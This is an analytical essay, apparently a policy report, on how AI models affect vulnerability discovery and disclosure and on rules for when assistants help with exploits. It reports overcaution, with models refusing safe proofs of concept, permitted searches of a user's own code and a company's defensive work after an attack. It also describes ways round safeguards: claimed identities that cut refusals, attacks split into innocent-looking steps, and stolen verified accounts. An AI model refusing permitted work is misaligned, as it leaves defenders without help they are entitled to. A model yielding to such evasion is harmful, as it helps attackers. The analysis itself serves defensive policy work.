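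Suppose a group with a secret Tidewell exploit breaks into two servers a week, or about 90 in 312 days. If disclosure then makes attacks 100 times as frequent, attackers break into the next 90 servers in about three days. Measured by number of victims, the flaw soon does far more harm after disclosure than before it. But none of the first 90 victims could have installed a patch, and the group could choose them carefully because it was in no hurry.

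The study also can't include zero-days that nobody ever discovered, because it starts from flaws that became public. It therefore probably understates the harm from the best-hidden zero-days, by an amount nobody can measure.

More importantly, the pattern depends on zero-days being scarce. An attacker who uses one against thousands of servers is likely to get caught, and then the vendor fixes the flaw. Losing a zero-day this way matters much less if a model can find another for a few thousand dollars than if finding one takes months of expert work. The criminals in Google's report were ready to use a zero-day in a mass attack. If many others become willing to do the same, zero-days could cause as many break-ins as n-days do, with no patch to limit them. Google's count of exploited zero-days rose in 2026, but not nearly that much.

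So zero-days are worse for each victim, but they usually haven't done more total harm than known vulnerabilities. An AI company that used the total to justify helping with zero-days would be relying on zero-days being scarce, and its own models make them less scarce.

### How often two people find the same flaw

How safe it is to keep a flaw secret depends on how likely somebody else is to find it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the think tank RAND, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private research group had collected. On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years after its discovery. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the collection.

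At that rate, the chance that an outsider discloses a given flaw during a 90-day disclosure period is about 1.5%, so waiting quietly for a patch was then fairly safe. The low rate also meant that researchers' reports seldom led to patches for flaws that attackers were secretly keeping.

In April 2026, according to The Decoder, Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop complete purchases without paying, and learned that ten people had already reported it within six weeks. Someone who sorts such reports told Anand that once one person uses an AI tool to find a flaw, nearly identical reports arrive within days. Anand asks how many others found the flaw without reporting it.

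This is a single case, which Anand wrote about because it was striking. The RAND collection consisted of flaws that experts had considered worth keeping for years, while Anand's flaw was easy to exploit in an ordinary web shop. Several people might have found it in 2017 too. The comparison therefore can't show how much rediscovery has increased.

The PHP case is better evidence, because those flaws were hard to find and even harder to exploit. According to the Vanguard's summary, OpenAI and Wiz each found them independently after Calif had. OpenAI's independence is a little doubtful, since Calif was working under OpenAI's Patch the Planet program. Even so, within about eleven weeks, at least two teams found flaws that had survived for a decade. Anthropic's November test supports the same conclusion, since a model that rediscovers nearly 90% of a set of published flaws will presumably lead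 many of its users to the same ones.

Other data suggest that duplicates are still rare in less popular code. About five months into Project Glasswing, VulnCheck counted some 2,500 of Anthropic's open-source findings that had reached a maintainer, only two of which were marked as duplicates in the public record. Two is a minimum, because some of the 245 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn could also have been duplicates. Still, such a low count is hard to reconcile with a general rule that ten other people know about every flaw.

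Rediscovery has most likely risen a lot for flaws in popular software that widely available models can find, and less for other flaws. The reasoning behind Anthropic's July rule supports helping to search for those widely findable flaws. Flaws that only the best model can find are a harder problem. The rule would have blocked searches for them, and an attacker who used the model to find one might keep it secret for years. But if no defender ever looks, an attacker who found the flaw some other way might also keep it secret for years.

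### Repairs that end a flaw for everyone

The main argument for letting models search for flaws is that defenders have advantages attackers lack. Once Tidewell's vendor fixes the length check and customers install the update, the flaw is useless to everyone who knew about it, including people the vendor has never heard of. A defender can also search a program before releasing it, when there is nobody to attack. Carlini and colleagues compare models with fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge amounts of random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a basic part of how large projects defend themselves. Anthropic expects the same of models in the long run, but admits that attackers could benefit more at first if AI companies release them carelessly.

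The argument is strong when the people who find the flaws own the code. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws itself. In May, Anthropic said that business customers of Claude Security had used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own software.

It works much less well for open-source projects that depend on volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what its models have found in such projects. These are the figures for 2 November:

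| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them, up from 6% (97 of 1,596) in late May. But the number of reported flaws without a patch grew from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500 over the same period. The true number of unpatched flaws is somewhat lower, because Anthropic misses some repairs that maintainers make silently. The table also shows a gap between flaws found and flaws reported. Anthropic says human review limits the reporting rate, and it has many confirmed flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report. It sends most reports without outside review, in some cases because maintainers asked for this.

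In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), a maintainer describes a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people who search for flaws with language models. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down, because a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. A project with one part-time volunteer can't patch forty such flaws at once.

Bruce Schneier, who has written about security for decades, doubts the figures altogether. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he finds it odd that almost none of the flaws had a patch and objects that Anthropic expects people to trust it. He also disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic answers the objection about trust with a public list of digital fingerprints, one for each finding, so that anyone can later check that the company had the details when it said it did. The outside firms confirmed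 94% of the findings they reviewed, though Anthropic pays them. None of this shows how serious the unreviewed findings are.

The backlog of unfixed flaws is also dangerous because anyone who stole Anthropic's list would have thousands of zero-days. The shorter disclosure deadlines that begin in January 2027 may push vendors to act, but if volunteers keep patching at their current pace, many flaws will still be open when the deadlines pass.

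Better automation could change this. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, written by the developers of one AI system, describes how the system scans code, sorts the results, and then writes and tests a patch, while people choose the targets. OpenSSL is the library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. A report that arrives with a tested patch takes far less of a maintainer's time than one that only describes a problem. But a maintainer still has to decide whether to trust the patch, and curl, another widely used project, cancelled its reward program for reported bugs because it had received too many worthless AI-written reports.

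The defenders' argument therefore depends on who is searching and whether anyone will fix the flaws. A company that searches its own code gets nearly the full benefit. But if a stranger finds fifty flaws in Tidewell's code, its users benefit only when somebody fixes them, and the stranger has to keep the flaws secret until then.

### Flaws that are known to some people, or known in part

Anyone who wants one rule for known flaws and another for unknown ones also has to decide which rule covers flaws that are only half known. The cases of 2026 include at least six kinds of half-known flaws.

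| Situation | Example | What an exploit writer could start from | Could users install a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in public source code, not yet released | Dirty Frag, 5–7 May | The corrected code | No |
| Under an embargo that leaked | PHP, 20–21 October | Leaked details | No |
| Known only by rumour | A web library for the language OCaml, August | A rough idea of the problem | No |
| A variant of a known flaw | Dirty Frag, after Copy Fail | The published account of the earlier flaw | Only for the earlier flaw |
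| A known bug that nobody thinks exploitable | PHP, from 2024 | A description of the bug | No |
| Public, but never to be patched | PHP 7.3 and older | Patches for newer versions, public exploit code | No, they have to replace the software |

**Fixed but not released.** In late April, researchers published Copy Fail, a nine-year-old flaw in the Linux kernel that let any logged-in user take full control of the machine. Taeyang Lee had the initial idea, and an AI scan found the flaw in about an hour. According to The Decoder, Iranian attackers were using it within days. Dirty Frag, a second kernel flaw with the same effect on most versions of Linux, followed less than two weeks later (Tok, 2026, *Another Universal Linux Local Privilege Escalation (LPE) Vulnerability*).

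Hyunwoo Kim found the two flaws that make up Dirty Frag. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) reports that Kim told the kernel's maintainers privately on 29 and 30 April but also sent patches to a public mailing list for developers. On 5 May a maintainer added one of the fixes to public source code. On 7 May Kim gave the details to a private list for companies that distribute Linux, under a five-day embargo. The same day, an unrelated person published the details and an exploit for one of the flaws. With the distributors' agreement, Kim then published everything. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft saw attacks within 24 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the distributors' rush to release patches.

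People disagree about how the embargo broke. The Decoder reports that the other party had discovered the same kind of flaw independently. In a forum thread that john_strinlai (2026) took part in, a commenter argued that the kernel's developers had broken the embargo two days earlier by publishing the fix. If The Decoder is right, the exploit was for an unknown flaw, but if the commenter is right, somebody had read a public patch, as attackers do with n-days. The exploit and its victims would be the same either way, and an assistant asked to write the exploit could not have told which account was true.

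The Hacker News (2026) noted that Dirty Frag had no CVE number yet when Kim published. A company that defined "known" as "has a CVE record" would have treated a flaw with a public exploit as unknown.

The PHP developers had planned to release their patches on 21 October. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That seems right for August, but at least one attacker knew of the flaws before the patches were due. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Infosecurity Magazine) describes an attempt that Amazon recorded on one of its honeypots on 17 October. It came through an anonymizing network, and Amazon doesn't know how the sender learned of the flaws. Someone involved in preparing the patches may have leaked the flaws, or someone else may have found them with an AI model.

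On 20 October, information about the flaws spread more widely. Infosecurity Magazine says a user of the forum Hacker News posted some information. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) says a security firm allegedly published software containing the fixes a few hours early, and IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* says a working attack tool appeared. The differences matter for uplift because a hint leaves an attacker nearly all the work to do, a fix leaves less, and a working tool leaves almost none.

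French public offices, the Dutch cybersecurity centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline rather than wait. Amazon saw several different exploits from about 2 a.m. on 21 October, twelve hours before the planned announcement. Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions in total.

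Few of the attempts worked at first. The security company Sophos reported a successful break-in and then withdrew the report, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. TechRadar quotes a researcher who thinks most attempts failed partly because modern systems shuffle where a program sits in memory, but VulnCheck built an exploit that worked against several versions with that protection on. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported on 28 October that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls after attacks in four countries and had reached a network connected to the US government.

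Suppose someone had asked an assistant on the evening of 20 October to turn the leaked details into a reliable exploit. Thousands of people already knew about the flaws, but nobody could install a patch until the next day, so for website owners the flaws were as bad as unknown ones. Working exploits were also scarce, so the assistant could have helped an attacker a great deal. For many purposes, the worst time to help an attacker is when a flaw is public but has no patch and few working exploits.

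**Known by rumour**

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, shared a fix for a flaw that could let outsiders read files on a web server. tl;dr sec identifies the software as cohttp, an OCaml library for web traffic. Willison (2026) quotes Madhavapeddy as saying that suspicious requests matching the flaw reached his website within about ten minutes. Automated scanners send requests like these to web servers all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence. If it wasn't, the attackers were working from a public fix rather than a rumour.

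*AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy, who discovered that his AI agents could find an exploit from only a rough idea of the problem. He knows the software unusually well, which may have helped. But if a rough idea is often enough, much of what people now publish about unfixed flaws gives attackers useful information. A patient attacker could, for example, have a model search the products named in Project Zero's list of reported flaws. An assistant asked to "find the flaw that Google reported last week" would be looking for an unknown flaw with a very good hint.

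**Variants.** Kim describes Dirty Frag as extending the class of bugs that Copy Fail belongs to. Anyone who understood Copy Fail knew what kind of mistake to look for, yet nobody had reported the two instances of it in Dirty Frag. Administrators who had blocked Copy Fail by disabling the part of the kernel it used were still vulnerable to Dirty Frag. Similarly, two days after the main PHP patches, PHP's developers published advice on a related flaw that remained in fully updated versions, though exploiting it required an unusual setup.

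Studying a published flaw and looking for others like it is ordinary defensive work, and the vendor should do it. It also leads directly from a known flaw to an unknown one. In the tests on compiled programs, GPT-5.6 went from one to the other without being asked when the repaired flaw turned out to be too weak.

Some bugs are known, but nobody thinks they can be exploited. In the PHP case, the discovery was how to exploit a known bug. Microsoft's "Exploitation Unlikely" flaws are a milder example because they had patches, but Mythos Preview gained full control through one of them. A rule that treats known flaws as safe to exploit could have let a model produce one of the most dangerous exploits of the year, on the grounds that somebody had described the bug in 2024.

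PHP's developers released full updates only for the four newest branches of the language. TechRadar's *PHP releases emergency fixes* reports that they provided minimal source code fixes for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, which they no longer normally support. Versions 7.3 and older got no fix. According to IBTimes UK, one scan found about 884,000 computers on the internet running version 8.1 or older. Many of their owners would have to build the fix themselves or move to a newer version, which can break an old website.

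On these computers, the flaw will stay public and unpatched. In the exposure model, delaying an exploit hardly helps a machine that never gets a patch, so an assistant's refusal does little to protect the owner. An administrator who needs to persuade a reluctant employer to pay for a replacement may have the best reason of anyone to ask for a demonstration.

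## Five ways to draw the line, tested on the same requests

An assistant still has to respond to requests about half-known flaws, so its developer needs a rule that covers them. Five simple rules cover most of what companies and researchers have proposed. Real policies combine these rules, but each is easier to judge when tested alone on the same requests.

### The rules

Under the publication rule, the assistant helps with any flaw that is already public, even by writing an exploit, and refuses to find or exploit unreported ones. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI handles requests this way. The nearest published support comes from safety frameworks, which apply to whole models rather than individual requests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, nearly every member company treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major threshold, because it marks a jump from exploiting known weaknesses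 to finding new ones.

Under the time rule, the assistant refuses to write an exploit while the patch is new. It becomes less strict once most systems have the patch or a working exploit is public. No well-known proposal ties an assistant's answers to the age of a patch, though GitHub's policy also changes with circumstances. The closest proposal is *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which argues that AI companies should give defenders each new model before its public release. Defenders would then be one model generation ahead of attackers for a while. The time rule is meant to give them a similar lead for each patch.

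Under the baseline rule, an assistant refuses only help that goes beyond what an attacker could get elsewhere. Anthropic's July rule for finding flaws was an example.

The stage rule divides the work into steps: explaining or finding a flaw, writing a proof of concept, writing an exploit, and attacking live targets. The assistant stops at one of them. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* illustrates the steps with three requests about the same code. Scanning the code for flaws contributes minimally to an attack. Scanning it and writing exploits for any flaws found contributes meaningfully, and doing all of that plus finding and attacking targets is close to full automation.

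Under the identity rule, the answer depends on who is asking and whether they have authority over the target. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls for stronger vetting and monitoring as capabilities become more powerful or permissive.

### The requests

All but one of these six people give a good reason, but an attacker could send the same words.

- A college instructor wants an exploit for a flaw from 2019, for students to use on a practice server. Metasploit already has a module for it.
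- On 7 May 2026, a school's administrator who has installed the Tidewell patch wants a PoC that crashes only the old version, to check that the patch worked.
- On 14 April 2026, the day of the Tidewell patch, somebody supplies the old and new versions and asks for a working exploit, without giving a reason.
- A company that makes accounting software wants a search of its own source code for unknown flaws.
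- A freelance researcher wants a search of Tidewell's source code, because the vendor pays a bounty for reported flaws.
- A hospital technician wants an exploit for a public flaw in a patient monitor whose maker no longer issues patches. The technician hopes to persuade the managers to replace it. Nobody has published an exploit.

| Request | Publication rule | Time rule | Baseline rule | Stage rule | Identity rule |
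|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old exploit for a training lab | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Allow if the college is verified |
| PoC to check a recent patch | Allow | Allow, unless the rule also covers PoCs | Probably allow | Allow | Allow if the school is verified |
| Exploit from this morning's patch | Allow, if a patch counts as publication | Refuse | Refuse if other models can't write it | Refuse | Allow only for a verified tester with the target's permission |
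| Search of the user's own code | Refuse | No answer | Allow for flaws that other models would find | Allow | Allow if the company is verified |
| Search of Tidewell for a bounty | Refuse | No answer | Allow for flaws that other models would find | Allow | Allow if the researcher is verified and the bounty's terms permit it |
| Exploit for the abandoned device | Allow | Refuse until an exploit is public | Depends on the device | Refuse | Allow if the hospital is verified and approves |

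### Where the answers differ

Under the publication rule, an assistant would refuse to help a company search its own code for unknown flaws, but would give a stranger an exploit on the morning a patch is released. Few people would want either result. The rule depends only on whether a flaw is public, not on whether the person looking for it can repair it or how few people have installed the patch.

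The training lab request matters least, although the rules give different answers to it. Because students and attackers alike can already run the Metasploit module, refusing delays the instructor by a few minutes and agreeing gives an attacker almost nothing. When good exploit code is already public, either mistake does little harm, and a company can reasonably choose whichever answer is simpler to enforce.

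The time rule doesn't cover either search, because there is no patch to count the days from. A company that adopted it would need another rule for unknown flaws.

Only the identity rule separates the accounting company from the bounty hunter. That difference matters somewhat for whether anyone will fix the flaws the model finds. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that report flaws to the people who maintain the code. Where the search was built into the maintainers' own workflow, they fixed 71% of the flaws within 90 days. Outside maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of the reports that finders had carefully selected, but only 5% to 26% of those sent in bulk. The programs also differed in their targets and in the severity of the flaws, so the reporting method explains only part of the difference in fix rates.

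A bounty hunter who sends the Tidewell vendor two well-tested reports is probably helping the vendor, which has asked for such reports. Anthropic also cites the US government's view that responsible disclosure of a new flaw is nearly always in the national interest. But Anthropic's July list classed bug bounties as high-risk, along with penetration testing, presumably because a bounty hunter's work looks so much like an attacker's.

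The patient monitor is the hardest case. An exploit would stay useful for as long as the hospital uses the device, but a refusal that only delays the exploit does little to protect a machine that never gets a patch. Xiao and colleagues expect devices like this to become more exposed as exploits get cheaper. Governments advise isolating systems that cannot get patches, though Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of how well that works. The technician may not need an exploit to persuade the managers. Showing them the monitor freezing on a test bench could be enough, and the stage rule allows the assistant to help with a crash.

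### Whether an assistant can tell what is known

The publication rule fails if the assistant can't tell whether a flaw is public. The time and baseline rules need much the same information. An assistant could get this information from its training, what the user says, or a live search of public records.

Training is the weakest of these. A model's training data ends some time before anyone uses the model, so the data can't show that a flaw disclosed afterwards is already known. Lbath and colleagues counted 16,949 new CVE records in October 2026 alone, almost four times as many as in January. At October's rate, a model whose data ended three months ago would be missing about 50,000 records. A model can still exploit flaws that are missing from its training data. Mythos Preview took full control of Windows through flaws that became public after its training data ended, but only the patches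 and advisories the researchers had supplied showed it that the flaws were published.

A user can also be wrong or lie about whether a flaw is known. Someone who has found a new flaw in Tidewell can describe it as an old one. To check, the assistant would have to compare the code with a CVE record, which may be only a paragraph long and could fit two different mistakes in the same function. Even when the user is honest, the model may end up working on a different flaw, as GPT-5.6 sometimes did in the tests on compiled programs.

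An assistant could catch some of these cases by running its exploit on the newest version of the program, much as Anthropic's grader ran Firefox exploits on the repaired engine. If the exploit still works, it uses an unfixed flaw. But the assistant has to write the exploit before it can run this check. It also needs a copy of the newest version, which it is unlikely to have for a patient monitor.

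A live search works well for old flaws, and would quickly confirm that the instructor's flaw has a CVE record, a patch and a Metasploit module. It works much less well in the first weeks, when the answer matters most. *PoCEvolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,803 CVEs with a patch on GitHub. For 97.1% of them, the fix was public before the CVE record, by a median of 18 days and a mean of 147. During that time, a search of the CVE list would have found nothing, although anyone could read the repaired code. The sample covers only a small part of the CVE list and excludes most commercial software, whose makers don't publish their code.

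The Tidewell case shows what a search would return on four days in April 2026 if CISA added the flaw to its catalogue three days after the first attack.

| Date | Result of the search | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | No CVE record and no patch | The fix has been in the public source code for two days |
| 15 April | A patch, but no CVE record | Anyone can compare the two versions |
| 20 April | A CVE record, a patch and no known attacks | The same |
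| 23 April | A CVE record, a patch and no known attacks | Attacks began the day before |

A CVE record proves that a flaw is public, but a flaw without one may be public too. CISA's catalogue also has gaps. Among the flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median wait was two to five days, and only about a quarter to a third were listed by the date of the record. The time rule depends most on the number of Tidewell servers that still lack the patch, and no public register gives that number.

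Better records would not fix the publication rule. On 20 April the search correctly shows that the flaw has been published, so the assistant would write an exploit for it, even though nearly every customer still has the flaw and no exploit code is public.

A contributor to an open-source security mailing list also questioned the distinction between known and unknown flaws. In a message published by Openwall (2026), the contributor argued that flaws discovered by language models "should be considered already publicly known", because any model will give a similar result to the next person who asks a similar question. That is sensible advice for a maintainer deciding how quickly to act, but it overstates how widely these flaws are known, since VulnCheck found very few duplicates among Anthropic's reports. If the flaws were already publicly known, the publication rule would permit an exploit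 for anything a public model could find.

### How long a patch stays fresh

A company that adopted the time rule would have to choose a waiting period, and no single period suits all software. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organizations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices, according to Xiao and colleagues, and forces a restart on day 11. Tidewell's users take 43 days to patch half of their servers and 230 days to patch 95%. A 30-day wait would be longer than necessary for well-managed Windows computers, but would end while most Tidewell servers were still unpatched.

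Relaxing the limits when a working exploit appears is also awkward. Suppose somebody posts one for Tidewell two days after the patch. The assistant may then write exploits while nearly every server is still vulnerable. The usual defence is that attackers already have the public code, so another copy adds little. That defence only works if the assistant just reproduces the code, and much public exploit code needs repair before it works on other versions.

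The time rule's main weakness is that defenders need attack code at the same time as attackers do. Tran and colleagues found that 70.2% of the patches they examined contained no test files, so a customer who wants to check one has no ready-made test to run. Checking is worthwhile, since Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% did not fully remove the flaw. PaperCut's first emergency patch failed in this way, and an assistant following a strict time rule would have refused to help find that failure in the week when hundreds of schools and companies needed a working patch.

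A narrower version could allow PoCs and restrict only exploits. The school's administrator would then get the crash PoC on 7 May. This version doesn't help with a flaw like React2Shell, where a convincing test and an exploit are nearly the same thing. The company could instead exempt verified defenders during the waiting period, which would turn the time rule into an identity rule for the first few weeks.

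### How often the baseline moves

The baseline rule gives sensible answers to most of the six requests if someone has measured the baseline recently. Other tools are already good at producing PoCs like the school's. Tran and colleagues' system turned patches for JavaScript packages into working PoCs in up to 85.3% of cases, for at most 25 cents each on average. Some of those flaws are years old, so the models may have seen PoCs for them in training. But Kimi K3 also triggered most of the flaws in the test on compiled programs.

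The answer to the request for an exploit from this morning's patch can change within months. In July 2026, the open-weight Kimi K3 was still far behind the best closed models at writing browser exploits. GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, came out later, four months after Anthropic's partners had received Mythos Preview. In a comparison that Anthropic ran and Lbath and colleagues report, GLM 5.3 developed complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 14%. A company whose best model was about as good as Mythos Preview would have had to refuse such requests in early summer and could have started to allow them after GLM 5.3's release.

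However, that result doesn't apply to everything. An open model that matches a closed one on one set of targets may trail far behind it on others, and closed models have improved since Mythos Preview. The company would have to test web applications, browsers, operating systems and devices separately, and repeat the tests whenever a strong open model came out. It would also need to decide whose alternatives count, because when companies cite one another, each company's looser limits become a reason for the next to loosen its own.

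Someone must then use the measurements to judge the request at hand, which even specialists find hard. When the security firm Irregular asked experts how much skill various requests required, they disagreed over whether one request needed the skill of an apprentice or a practitioner. The patient monitor request would be even harder to judge. Old devices often lack modern protections, so an open model might be able to write the exploit, but few people will have tested one on that particular monitor.

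The baseline rule also has an odd effect when the company asks for a search of its own code. The assistant would report the flaws that any good model could find and withhold those that only it could find. The company most needs help with the withheld flaws, because its other tools will miss them.

### Where a PoC becomes a weapon

An assistant can apply the stage rule without knowing a flaw's age or anything about other models. But the rule requires a clear boundary between stages, and PoCs don't provide one.

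In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) built a test around this problem from 430 tasks based on known flaws and hacking competitions. They turned each task into three requests: explain a flaw in the code, write a PoC, and write an exploit. Three security experts rated how close each PoC would bring an attacker to a weapon. At level 1, a PoC only shows that the flaw can be triggered, as Tidewell's crash does. At level 2, the attacker gets some limited effect. At level 3, the attacker gets a powerful, reusable ability, such as control over what the program does next. At level 4, the PoC achieves the attack's goal or nearly does.

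The researchers treated levels 1 and 2 as safe. They checked this boundary by asking two open-weight models to write exploits with and without a finished PoC, and found that usefulness to an attacker jumped between levels 2 and 3. With a level 4 PoC, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, up from 15 without one. With a level 3 PoC, it succeeded on 17 of 24, up from 14, and MiMo V2.6 Pro succeeded on 18, up from 11.

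By this standard, 157 of the 430 PoC requests were safe and 273 were risky. The risky share is probably higher than in everyday use, because many of the tasks came from collections of flaws with known exploits. Still, a rule allowing every PoC would allow a great deal of attack code.

Current models don't distinguish safe PoCs from risky ones. Five of the seven closed models refused every PoC and every exploit, including all 157 safe PoCs. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the safe PoCs and 13% of the risky ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused safe PoCs more often than risky ones, at 93% and 76%.

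A blunt rule of explaining every flaw but refusing all PoCs and exploits does rather well on the researchers' main score, which adds the share of safe requests allowed to the share of risky requests refused and subtracts one. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that refused everything would score 0. The blunt rule would score 0.733. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 0.724 by following that rule almost exactly. But the rule also refuses the kind of PoC that the school's administrator wants.

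A finer rule would be hard to teach, because people disagree about where the boundary lies. Pairs of experts agreed on a PoC's level only 52.5% of the time, and on whether it was safe or risky 82.4% of the time.

The test also shows that a model can refuse requests that its company's rules allow. Anthropic says that all users may search for flaws in their own source code. Yet Opus 5.5 allowed so few of the safe requests that it must have refused nearly half of those that only asked it to find and explain a flaw. Almost all refusals by closed models came from the companies' filters rather than the models' own judgement. The accounting company could therefore be refused even though the rule permits its request.

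Filters can also act too late. Opus 4.8 used an average of about 247,000 tokens (the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes) before a filter stopped it. In 12 cases involving Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the model's workspace already contained a working PoC or exploit when the refusal came. Newer models mostly stopped sooner, and GPT-6 Astra nearly always refused at once.

The stage rule's other weakness is that an attacker can split late-stage work into requests that each look like an early stage. The *Content-Based Framework* acknowledges that judging requests one at a time cannot catch this. A company has to watch what an account does over days or weeks, and even that can be difficult if the attacker uses several accounts or several companies' models.

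### Who gets verified, and who doesn't

Under the identity rule, every answer in the table depends on a check outside the conversation, because anyone can type a claim about who they are, and such claims can change how a model responds. Saebo and colleagues added short, innocent explanations of who was asking to 50 of their tasks. One closed model's refusal rate for risky requests fell from 54.5% to as low as 20.8%. Another model still refused every risky request, but its rate of helping with safe ones fell from 53.4% to as low as 37%.

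Campbell and colleagues had found something similar with older models. When student defenders used words such as "exploit", the models refused 28.7% of their requests, and 50% when the students also said they were authorized.

Checking who someone is doesn't settle whether they may attack a particular system. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, write that AI agents "cannot reliably verify legitimate authorization". They suggest looking at the target instead. Agents would always refuse to attack systems in government, healthcare, power and transport, always agree to attack obvious practice targets, and decide the rest by context. Under this scheme, an agent would help with the training lab but refuse the hospital technician, even with the hospital's full approval. The researchers admit that most security work falls in the category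 decided by context.

Agents would also have to recognize the target. Agents examined their surroundings and then refused, as the researchers wanted, in only 18 of 800 runs against realistic copies of websites in those four sectors. The eight models tested are older than today's best, so newer ones may do better.

Verification excludes many people who do useful work. The Frontier Model Forum warns that small organizations may lack the staff to pass strict vetting. Individual researchers may have no track record. Lbath and colleagues found that 70% of the credits for flaws disclosed in 2026 went to people who had never been credited in a CVE record, up from 51% in 2025. Some of these newcomers probably started because AI models had made the work easier. A rule that required past discoveries would have turned most of them away, and it might also exclude the freelancer who wants to search Tidewell.

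OpenAI intends to reach small hospitals, school districts and water utilities through intermediaries, such as companies that run security for others. This seems right for organizations that could not operate a powerful model safely. But OpenAI also says approved customers cannot extend their access to outside customers, so the intermediary would probably have to do the work itself. The school's administrator would get a tested server but not the model, and only if the school could afford the intermediary.

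Verified access also depends on timing, because a company under attack has no time to apply for it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face found that leading closed models refused critical parts of its defensive work, Saebo and colleagues report. It switched to open-weight models that it ran itself. Verified access might have prevented those refusals if Hugging Face had obtained it before the attack.

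Attackers, meanwhile, can try to get access through someone else's verification. The Forum lists forged credentials, people who change jobs, and insiders at legitimate organizations. Stealing an account is simpler, because a criminal who takes over a testing firm's account gets the access the firm was granted after checks on its history and staff. Illicit resellers already sell access to ordinary models, and verified accounts would presumably sell for more.

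OpenAI keeps monitoring approved accounts for signs of compromise, and it can require a new login, lower an account's usage limit, move it to a lower tier or close it. These measures limit how long a thief can use an account, but they work less well against someone who needs only one exploit, which a model may finish in an hour.

Nobody has shown how much misuse identity checks prevent. Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for them as weak because companies have deployed the checks but published no measured effect. The checks may still prevent some misuse, but this is hard to measure. A criminal who gives up at the passport check doesn't appear in any statistics, and one who moves to an open-weight model looks the same as one who never tried. For the exploit from this morning's patch, the check helps only while the verified model is clearly better than the free ones.
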